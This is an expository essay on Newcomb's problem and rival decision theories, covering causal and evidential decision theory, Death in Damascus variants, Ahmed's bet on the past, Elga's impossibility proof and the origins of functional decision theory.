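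The case for cutting the act off from its causes is weaker when the predictor has modelled the agent's reasoning. Her act comes from the state that the predictor examined, and the calculation ignores this. Ignoring it seems harmless when the forecast is based on a blood test. With exact twins, however, she holds her twin's choice fixed while varying her own, so she compares situations in which the same reasoning from the same inputs reaches two different conclusions. Functional decision theory avoids this by intervening on the algorithm instead of the act. Some philosophers have tried to reach one-boxing while still reasoning causally about acts, by finding a causal path from the agent's choice to the money.

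### If the act could cause the forecast

Backward causation would be the simplest way for CDT to recommend one box. If her choice caused the earlier forecast, P(full | do(one box)) would be 0.99 and P(full | do(both boxes)) would be 0.01. CDT would give the same values as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Spohn says that nobody has disputed this conditional, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that causation runs backwards here. Nozick excluded the possibility in 1969.

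But a CDT agent can act on the possibility of backward causation without being convinced of it. Lewis's version of the theory lets her treat it as one hypothesis among several. One-boxing gains her $979,000 if the hypothesis is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once she gives the hypothesis a probability above 1/980, or about 0.1%.

The same calculation applies to trickery, which is a more likely explanation of a long run of correct forecasts. If there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the predictor can secretly change the contents after she chooses, and uses this power to keep up its record, she should take one box on purely causal grounds. Neal reports that in 2004 the philosopher Phyllis McKay considered whether someone facing a perfect predictor might reasonably come to believe in backward causation. McKay decided that this raised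 too many new problems and considered cheating by the predictor instead. The usual statement of the problem rules out both backward causation and cheating, so an agent who is certain of that statement doesn't have these reasons to one-box.

### Deciding before the predictor looks

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. Two-boxers traditionally explain why they end up with less money than one-boxers by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn came to find this answer "self-pitying". He wanted to keep causal decision theory and still take one box.

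His idea is easiest to see in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device reads her intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks. If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, and because she can foresee this, she can't form the intention. If she instead decides before midnight to drink, firmly enough that she will refuse to reconsider, that one decision causes both the device's reading and the drinking. CDT recommends this decision because the $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness.

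The usual causal diagrams include the act but not the state of belief, desire and intention that produces it. Eells added this decision state to the diagram for Newcomb's problem, along with a hidden cause of both the state and the forecast, and his argument from self-knowledge then leads to two-boxing. Spohn later made the decision state itself the common cause of the act and the forecast. If being decided on one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the box, it is the better state to be in, and the act follows from it.

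Unlike EDT, this model can distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. In the smoking lesion, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. The gene causally precedes the agent's decision, so Spohn advises her to smoke. He would advise against smoking if the *desire* caused cancer by a route other than cigarettes, because then she would be better off without the desire.

Converting this model back into an ordinary decision problem raises a technical difficulty. When one removes a common cause from a diagram, an arrow has to join its two effects to preserve the correlation. By Spohn's general rule the arrow follows the order of time, so it would run from the forecast to the act, and the intervention would delete it. For this case he reverses the arrow so that it survives. He insists that the reversed arrow represents only the common cause left out of the simpler diagram, not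 backward causation. He argues that an effect of the decision that came after the act would keep its arrow, and that the timing of an effect should not matter when the same decision causes it. This seems reasonable if the agent is choosing her decision state, but it assumes what he needs to show if she is choosing only the act.

The more serious difficulty is that the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, by being rational, and may discover this when she deliberates. People believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question, and he thinks decisions can be like this. He admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they have long held and reach a different conclusion. If she arrives at the boxes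 still undecided, her decision comes too late to cause the forecast, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn's model gives her a good reason to be committed to one-boxing when the predictor examines her, but no reason to commit to it afterwards.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* is a reply to Spohn that also concludes in favor of one-boxing. It adds non-causal knowledge to the causal model, an approach its author considers more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story.

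### Possibly being the simulation

Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others proposed using replicas to predict people without asking what it would be like to be a replica. If the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail, and a good enough simulation of a person is conscious, then someone deliberating in front of two boxes can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Neal suggested this in 2006, a year after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did.

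If she is the simulation, her choice comes before the predictor fills the real box, and it causes the forecast in the ordinary way. Give each possibility a probability of one half. Taking one box instead of two then costs the real participant $1,000 if she is real, and gains the real participant $1,000,000 if she is simulated. The causal expected gain is

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends one box. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the simulation is. EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy. For a nearly perfect simulation this is about twice the causal figure, because EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other participant's.

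For the argument to work, the simulated agent must care about what the real one receives. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down soon after it chooses, so the simulated agent will never receive any money. If the agent would care only about herself even if she were the simulation, then her choice matters to her only if she is real, and CDT tells her to take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure which she is. Someone that strict about who counts as herself might also have to stop caring about her future self.

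She doesn't have to care much, because the stakes are so unequal. If she is equally likely to be simulated or real, one-boxing is better as long as she values a dollar for the real participant at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. If she cares about the real participant as much as herself, one-boxing is better whenever the chance that she is simulated exceeds 1 in 1,001.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. If every version of the participant takes one box with the same probability, the best probability is about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The gain comes from the rare occasions when the real participant takes both boxes after at least two simulations took only one. The amount is trivial, but the example shows that the argument does not require all the copies to choose alike.

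The argument doesn't apply to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Both twins are real, and whichever one she is, defecting gets her another $1,000. If she cares about her twin's money, she should cooperate, but that would be true even if they reasoned differently.

### Forecasts from categories and forecasts from simulations

Neal uses the simulation argument as half of a larger case for CDT. He argues that people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for 57 years because they discuss it without saying how the predictor works. He considers two prediction methods and concludes that the agent should take both boxes under one method and a single box under the other.

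A predictor without fantastic powers could sort people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course and are under 180 cm tall, and base its forecasts on how often people in each category had one-boxed. In one of Neal's examples, 5% of people in a group making up 80% of the population would one-box, as would 55% of the remaining 20%. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. This is far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT and CDT begin to recommend different choices.

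An experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 suggests that such a scheme could work. They told 40 participants that a program from MIT had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted what they would do in a Newcomb problem, played for small stakes. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because the rule was chosen and tested on the same 40 people.

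EDT and CDT conflict only if the agent doesn't know too much about the predictor's method. If she knows that the predictor only asked whether she was a philosophy student, and that nearly all philosophy students two-box, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about its contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Neal shows that the two theories can still conflict if she doesn't know her category, or doesn't know how people in it usually choose.

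He thinks she should then take both boxes, for the same reason that she should smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Her choice and the forecast match because of shared upbringing, education, genes and much else, and she can't influence any of these by choosing. If she knew exactly which causes were at work, he thinks, she would see that two-boxing was best. Since this holds for every possible set of causes, two-boxing should also be best when she doesn't know which set is the real one. Ahmed's reply about the medical test applies here too, so a committed evidentialist will reject this last step.

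Neal requires the agent to have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking could influence the forecast. If the predictor bases its forecast on categories the agent belongs to, all the deliberation Neal is advising her on comes too late to affect the box. If the predictor simulates her, the simulated deliberation comes early enough to affect the box, and she can't tell whether that deliberation is hers.

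Neal also argues that only a simulation could predict choices with near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, because some people's choices depend on passing thoughts or even on whether a pencil breaks. If he is right, the intuition in favour of one-boxing is strongest when CDT also recommends one-boxing, and an agent following CDT chooses correctly in both cases.

Neal's two methods of prediction may not cover every kind of predictor. A predictor might follow the steps of the agent's argument without creating a conscious simulation of her, just as one calculator can match another without either being conscious. The agent would then have no chance of being the simulation, but her reasoning and the predictor's model of it would still reach the same conclusion. Neal says briefly that an unconscious simulation should count as a forecast from categories, which would mean taking both boxes, but he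 doesn't argue for this.

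## Predictors and laws of nature that make causal reasoning lose

A CDT agent should do the same thing in Newcomb's problem however her expectations shift, but in Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, the better act changes as she makes up her mind.

An agent in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city she would choose and wrote it in his appointment book, and he must now go there whatever she does. His predictions are perfect. She survives if she is in the other city, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her.

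| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays** | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **She flees** | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let *p* be her probability that she will stay. Since Death never errs, *p* is also her probability that the book says Damascus. Her act cannot change the book, so

- C(stay) = (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000
- C(flee) = *p* × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If she is certain that she will stay, *p* is 1, and fleeing is worth $999,000 while staying is worth nothing. If she is certain that she will flee, *p* is 0, and staying is worth $1,000,000 while fleeing loses $1,000. Settling on either city therefore gives her a strong reason to choose the other. The two acts have equal value when 1,000,000 − 1,000,000*p* = 1,000,000*p* − 1,000, which gives *p* = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%.

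An EDT agent expects to die in either city. She values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, so she stays. Functional decision theory also recommends staying.

### Coming to rest at 50.05%

Suppose a CDT agent starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Fleeing is then worth $899,000 and staying $100,000, so it seems she should flee. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, objects to making a binding choice at this point, because the agent has not yet used all her information about what her acts would cause. She has just learned that fleeing looks better, which makes it more likely that she will flee, and so more likely that Death is heading for Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that sometimes an agent's only new information comes from her own deliberation.

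Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process, an approach now known as deliberational CDT. The agent compares each act with the value of her present indecision, which is the average value of the two acts weighted by her probability of performing each. When she is 90% likely to stay, this is 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 899,000 = $179,900. Fleeing is worth more, so she becomes somewhat more likely to flee. When she is 60% likely to stay, fleeing is still worth more, at $599,000 against $400,000. If she overshoots to 40%, staying is worth more, at $600,000 against $399,000, and she becomes more likely to stay. With suitable rules for the size of each step, she settles at 50.05%, where each act is worth $499,500 and she has no reason, on this calculation, to change her probabilities.

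Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do once she reaches the equilibrium. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, report that Joyce permits either act, while the philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines only what she should believe about her choice. Soares and Levinstein themselves have her toss a mental coin that comes up "stay" 50.05% of the time. They argue that if she often faced such problems and stayed 90% of the time, her 50.05% credence in staying would be badly calibrated.

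Death can foresee how the mental coin will land, so she dies in either city. She also pays $1,000 to flee 49.95% of the time, which costs her $499.50 on average and gains her nothing. If she dies in Aleppo, a causalist can truthfully say that she would have lived had she stayed in Damascus. Soares and Levinstein call this "cold comfort", since she already knew that she would die wherever she went. The $499,500 that she assigns to each act is an average over what would happen if she acted against a forecast that she knows will be right, so it does not estimate how well she will do.

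### The psychopath button

The philosopher Andy Egan published a similar problem in 2007. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she would much rather live with them than die. She is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 units to her and her death is worth −100. If *s* is her probability of being a psychopath, then C(press) = 10 × (1 − *s*) − 100*s*, which is positive when *s* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Before deliberating, she thinks it very unlikely that she will press, and puts *s* at 2%. Pressing is then worth 7.8 units, so a CDT agent who acts on that estimate presses the button and almost certainly dies.

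As an agent deliberates, she thinks it more likely that she is a psychopath the more inclined she is to press the button. If 95% of those who press are psychopaths and 1% of those who refrain are, her probability of pressing settles at about 8.6%. The worse death is for her, the lower this probability is. If death meant a loss of 1,000 units, even the 1% chance of being a psychopath that she gives herself when sure of refraining would be enough to keep her from pressing.

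Joyce concludes that CDT handles Egan's cases exactly right, and Soares and Levinstein, who reject CDT, agree that the deliberational version comes close. Wolfgang Schwarz says that CDT never told the agent to decide to press, only to become undecided. He notes that Ahmed treats this as an alternative to CDT, not as an application of it. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* instead accepts that CDT recommends pressing, and argues from what causalists already accept about Newcomb's problem that this is no counterexample. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) had also concluded that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against CDT. The button case does seem a weak objection, because CDT with deliberation makes pressing unlikely, and the remaining chance depends on figures that the story leaves open.

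### A coin that Death cannot predict

Ahmed's own case, from his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", is harder to answer. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and someone offers to sell the agent the toss of a truly random coin that will decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. She has a 50% chance of survival if she buys it and is certain to die if she chooses a city herself.

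At a price of $1,000, an EDT agent values the toss at $499,000 and choosing either city herself at nothing. She would pay anything up to $500,000. For a CDT agent, let *q* be the probability that Death is going to Damascus:

- C(stay) = (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000
- C(flee) = *q* × 1,000,000
- C(toss) = 500,000 − 1,000 = 499,000

Whatever *q* is, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500,000 or more, so the toss is never her best option, even at a price of one cent. Buying the toss would stop Death's forecast from matching her destination, but this adds nothing to the value she calculates for it, because she already treats the forecast as independent of where she goes.

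Schwarz replies to Ahmed in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*. A CDT agent in equilibrium is undecided between the two cities, so something other than deliberation must break the tie. Ahmed assumes that Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz works through the alternatives. With the figures used here, the average results are as follows.

| What Death can predict | Undecided CDT agent | EDT agent |
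|---|---|---|
| **Neither the tie-break nor the coin** | $500,000 | $499,000 |
| **Only the coin** | $500,000 | $0 |
| **Only the tie-break** | $0 | $499,000 |
| **Both** | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in two of these versions and worse only in Ahmed's. Schwarz argues that even in Ahmed's version CDT doesn't recommend indecision, because no act or state of indecision is stable. An undecided agent knows that Death will foresee the tie-break and that she will die, so buying the toss looks better to her than staying undecided. But once she is sure she will buy it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she would do better to pick one herself and save the fee.

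He admits that this is "a little awkward", but he finds some sense in it. If the fee were both her arms, an agent about to pay it might well wonder whether to go straight to Aleppo instead. He suggests that decision theory may have no advice here, or that it needs a further rule for choosing among unstable options. If that rule ranks each state by how good it looks from within, deciding to buy the toss comes out best, so a causalist who adds the rule could buy it.

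Soares and Levinstein offer another case, Death on Olympus, which doesn't depend on coins or tie-breaks. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, where she would talk to the gods if she died. Survival is worth $1,000 in this version. After the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
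| **Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Since Death will be wherever she goes, she gets $500 by climbing Olympus and nothing by going to either city. But wherever Death is, going to either city is at least $1 better than climbing, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. Soares and Levinstein think this is a reason to reject CDT. But a committed two-boxer has already refused to one-box, a dominated act that would have been a sign of great wealth, and has little reason to choose another dominated act for $500.

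### Two boxes at a dollar each

Two-boxers never lose money by playing Newcomb's game. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which a CDT agent could walk away for free but chooses a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate.

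Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing the $3. He pays $1 for an expected payout of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, an expected loss of 25 cents, so an EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent holds the seller's prediction fixed. He assigns one probability to her having predicted that he would buy the first box and another to her having predicted the second. These add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no higher than a half. The corresponding box has at least an even chance of containing $3, so he values it at $1.50 or more and buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. After paying, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

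Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, to lose 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a series of deals that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

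The seller needs only a slight edge over guessing, which weakens the possible defence that a true follower of CDT would be unpredictable. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values one of them at $1.01 or more, while she pays out an average of 99 cents. People are usually predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is completely predictable to a seller who has read its code. If the buyer has a coin, the seller can empty both boxes if she sees him toss it.

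Another defence of CDT is to accept the loss and note that CDT agents change their minds over time in Newcomb's problem too. Before the predictor examines her, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to one-boxing, but afterwards she takes both boxes. In that case, though, the examination ends her influence over the box, and no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday.

Causalists can also amend causal decision theory. Ratification doesn't help without an unpredictable coin, because a buyer who is certain to take one box would prefer the other, and a buyer who is certain to take neither would prefer either box to none. Choosing a whole policy on Monday avoids the 20-cent fee, but it doesn't prevent the 25-cent loss when there is only one sale. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion to answer the Frustrater, a closely related problem,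 but concedes that this is not a complete answer and that pure instability remains an open problem for causalists.

The most promising amendment that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss gives the buyer a range of probabilities for each box rather than a single one. On some of them the first box is probably empty, and on others the second is. He judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he keeps his dollar. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whichever probabilities he uses. The same rule would lead Ahmed's traveller to buy the coin toss, because each city is worth nothing in the worst case, while the toss is worth $499,000 wherever Death is going.

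Such caution also makes an agent refuse many bets that are good on average. But a cautious agent can refuse the boxes and buy the coin toss while still holding the forecast fixed. So these two cases count against CDT as most people formulate it, with a single probability for each state, but not against the dominance argument for two-boxing.

### A bet on the distant past

Ahmed's bet on the past, which he sets out in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, is a more direct challenge to dominance, and it needs no predictor. Suzie is certain of determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time fix everything that happens. She also believes that her choices are free in whatever sense makes it worth deliberating about them. She can raise her hand or lower it, and either movement places a bet on a proposition P:

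- P: the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **She raises her hand** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **She lowers her hand** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out beforehand.

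CDT nevertheless tells her to raise her hand. Nothing she does now affects the state of the world in 10 million BC. If *p* is her probability for P, then

- C(raise) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
- C(lower) = *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

and raising is ahead by $9 at every value of *p*. Deliberating for longer doesn't help, because the margin stays the same as her confidence shifts. Nor does judging each act by its worst case, since raising risks only $1 and lowering risks $10.

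The calculation relies on Lewis's standard account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. On this account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle", a tiny breach of the actual laws, would have led to the different choice. Ahmed uses this to redescribe Suzie's bet. Raising her hand pays $10 if the laws of nature fail in the next few minutes and costs $1 if they hold, while lowering it pays $1 if they hold. CDT recommends that she bet on the laws failing, even though she is certain that they will hold.

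A causalist might say that the agent should ignore two of the four outcomes in the table because they are impossible. That would leave only losing $1 and winning $1, and lowering her hand would be the obvious choice. Ahmed replies that CDT itself gives the impossible outcomes weight, because it evaluates her options by what would happen if she acted otherwise while the past stayed the same. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor also has impossible outcomes, and the argument for taking two boxes depends on them.

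Some causalists might prefer to give up determinism, or to deny that an agent whose act is determined is really choosing. Ahmed answers the first proposal with a version in which the laws are only probabilistic. Suppose that under these laws some past state Q is 20% likely if she raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q holds and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering pays $1 if Q holds and loses $3 otherwise. Raising her hand loses an average of 20 cents and lowering it gains 20 cents, but CDT favors raising because it leaves her $2 better off whether or not Q holds. As for the second proposal, people have to make decisions whatever the laws of physics turn out to be, and it would be strange if evidence for determinism were evidence that decision theory didn't apply to them.

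The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed reports that people respond to it differently. Everyone he tried it on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred to lower their hand. The causalists among them insisted that CDT didn't really recommend raising it. The survey was informal, but it suggests that even convinced two-boxers don't always accept dominance reasoning when the states lie outside their influence, so they need some other reason to take both boxes.

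### The past or the laws

The obvious repair is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. If Suzie had raised her hand instead of lowering it, the past would have been slightly different all the way back, and P would have been false. CDT would then recommend that she lower her hand.

But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a bet that defeats this repair. Let S be the state the universe was actually in yesterday at noon. The payoffs are the same, but the bet is now on the proposition that the laws, applied to S, require her to lower her hand. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, the proposition's truth value would have been the same too. Causal reasoning then again puts raising her hand $9 ahead of lowering it, but raising it is again certain to lose $1.

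She can't hold both the past and the laws fixed in the ordinary way, since under determinism they together leave only one act that she can perform. *Decision-making under determinism*, another post by Schwarz, shows why it is natural to want to hold both fixed. Her choice may be evidence about what her twin did yesterday or about what the laws are, but she controls neither, so she seems to have the same reason to hold each fixed.

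Elga (2021) proved in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that this difficulty affects a very wide class of theories, which he calls suppositional. In these theories, the value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities after they are adjusted for the supposition that she performs it. EDT and the main versions of CDT are all suppositional, and differ only in how the probabilities are adjusted.

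Elga's proof uses two problems. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose the agent thinks D more likely than not. In the first problem, she cares only about telling the truth. She endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

In the second problem, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small one if she keeps her hand down. She cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so this is Newcomb's problem with the truth of H in place of the full box. A causalist should therefore keep her hand down.

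No suppositional theory can recommend both choices if she has the same probabilities in each problem. P1 is her probability distribution on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P2 is her distribution on the supposition that she doesn't.

- Endorsing D in the first problem requires P1(D) to be greater than P2(not-D).
- If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so P1(D) is at most P1(H).
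- Keeping her hand down in the second problem, however large the prize for H, requires P1(H) to be at most P2(H).
- If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false, so P2(H) is at most P2(not-D).

The last three lines imply that P1(D) is at most P2(not-D), which contradicts the first line. Elga, a causal decision theorist, doesn't say which assumption to reject. He writes that the assumptions' appeal "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

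An evidentialist gives up the second choice. Causalists have tried several other responses. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose excluding from the calculation combinations of acts and circumstances that conflict with the laws. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, they consider adding impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals, so that an agent could suppose that she acts differently while the past and the laws stay the same. Joyce has argued that the dominance argument doesn't apply to problems like the second one. Elga also mentions Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which is not suppositional and allows both choices, though it faces a proposed counterexample.

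### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions whether the agent has the same probabilities in both problems by the time she acts. As in Damascus, her confidence about what she will do may shift as she deliberates, which would also change her view of what the laws predict. Because the prizes differ between the two problems, her confidence may shift in different directions.

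Fusco illustrates this with two offers to someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% confident that she will stay there rather than take a free bus to Secaucus. In one offer, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he forecast that she would go. Staying is worth 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 to her and going is worth 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's rules, she becomes more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look even better, until she is certain that she will stay.

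In the other offer, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he forecast that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever he forecast. This is a small Newcomb problem. Going always leaves her $5 better off, so she takes the bus and becomes confident that he predicted she would.

She starts both deliberations at 75%, but finishes one certain that she will stay and the other certain that she will go. No single set of final probabilities would support both choices. Fusco argues that Elga's proof shows only that the same is true of the bets on D and H, and that an agent could start with the same probabilities in his two problems and still make both choices that causalists want. If the agent faced both bets at once, the combined payoffs would create a new problem. Keeping her hand down would no longer dominate unless its small prize was worth more than the bet on D,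 so CDT would not have to recommend it.

The reply finds a gap between Elga's proof and his conclusion, but a causalist still needs a version of CDT that can exploit that gap. Kment shows that if the past would have been the same whatever the agent did, denying a deterministic law is at least as good as asserting it, whatever her probabilities are. Suppose the law is true and she asserts it. Had she denied it, a small miracle would have broken the law and made her denial true. Shifting probabilities cannot help a version of CDT that reasons this way. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that her approach doesn't need to settle it. In Ahmed's bet on the past, raising her hand is $9 better for Suzie at every probability, so shifting her probabilities through deliberation cannot change which option is better.

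### Kment's revision

Kment thinks that causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causation matters to choice. They usually say that an agent should pick the act likely to have the best effects. But suppose an agent can press a button that will improve the world, and she knows that if she doesn't, Mary will later press an equivalent button and cause the same improvement. The agent cares about the improvement and not about who causes it, so she has no reason to prefer pressing, even though, of her two options, only pressing would cause it.

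Kment thinks the agent should instead accept every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and ask which act would turn out best given those facts. To avoid the contradiction under determinism, he adds that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she assumes that the past and the laws allow it. Given determinism, they must then require it, so P is false and she loses $1. When she considers lowering her hand, she assumes that they allow that, and expects to win $1. She therefore lowers it.

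The result is a hybrid of the two older theories. An agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. Her overall evaluation of an act is an average of the two evaluations, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is.

If Kment is right, Ahmed's bets refute the practice of holding the past fixed while imagining acts that the past and the laws rule out, but they don't show that causation is irrelevant to choice. The argument for two-boxing relies on that practice whenever the predictor works from facts that fully determine the choice, so causalists who give up the practice lose the argument in those cases. Kment accepts this. His theory matches orthodox CDT on some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others, and he rejects the unrestricted dominance principle. On his view, an agent who is certain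 that facts outside her influence determine her act should take one box.

By the same rule, though, a convinced determinist would follow EDT everywhere. She would apparently have to give up smoking because of a lesion that smoking doesn't cause, unless she could already tell from her own desires whether she had it. Two people with identical evidence about the lesion could also get different advice if only one of them believed in determinism, which is hard to accept when neither can affect whether she has the lesion.

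## Choosing the output of one's algorithm

Like CDT, functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates options by intervening on a model of the situation, but the agent intervenes on the conclusion of her reasoning instead of on her act. She asks which output of her decision algorithm would give the best result, taking into account everything else that runs or models the same algorithm. Soares and Levinstein summarize the rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had argued no rational agent could consistently choose.

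### From Drescher to functional decision theory

The computer scientist Gary Drescher wrote *Good and Real* (2006) partly to reconcile choice with determinism, and returned to the subject in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. Suppose a state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his right hand now. Raising it neither changes nor causes the past, but he holds that he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. He reasons the same way about the million in the opaque box. Drescher described the theory in his book as "a modified evidentialist theory", and said that a convincing case would need an account of what *would be* so if someone acted differently, which the talk did not supply.

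In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, Wei Dai imagines an AI system's decision program, S, choosing its own output. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input receives Y. The choice also affects any program that calls a different subroutine with the same outputs as S. Dai treated the physical universe as one more program that calls S, so S should return whatever output makes the universe run best. The approach later became known as updateless decision theory because S never explicitly updates its probabilities on X. The hard part is estimating consequences that S cannot prove, which Dai left to an unwritten "mathematical intuition subroutine".

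Within a week Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he summarized as the rule that an agent should choose as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) added nodes for the results of computations to Pearl's causal diagrams. It also offered a formal version of superrationality, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know each other to be fully rational should cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the theory its present name and formula in 2017, and Soares and Levinstein published their defence of it in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

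### The formula

In the notation used for the other two theories, the value of an act A under FDT is

F(A) = P(S1 | do(FDT(P, G, x) = A)) × U(S1 and A) + P(S2 | do(FDT(P, G, x) = A)) × U(S2 and A) + …

and the agent performs the act with the highest F. CDT's formula has do(A) where this one has do(FDT(P, G, x) = A).

P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary facts, such as whether the box is full, and the results of calculations. One of its variables might be the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336.

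G is a graph of what depends on what. Some of its arrows represent ordinary causes. Others are logical and run from a computation to whatever depends on its result, such as from a sum to the displays of two calculators computing it. Pearl showed how to infer the causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody has a comparable method for the logical arrows, so Yudkowsky and Soares make the graph an input to the theory, which someone has to draw before the formula can be used to choose an action.

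The last input, x, is whatever the agent has observed, which in Newcomb's problem is nothing relevant. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but the difference doesn't affect the problems in this section.)

The node FDT(P, G, x) in the graph represents the output of the agent's algorithm when it runs on the inputs P, G and x. The agent sets this node to each act in turn and follows the arrows out of it.

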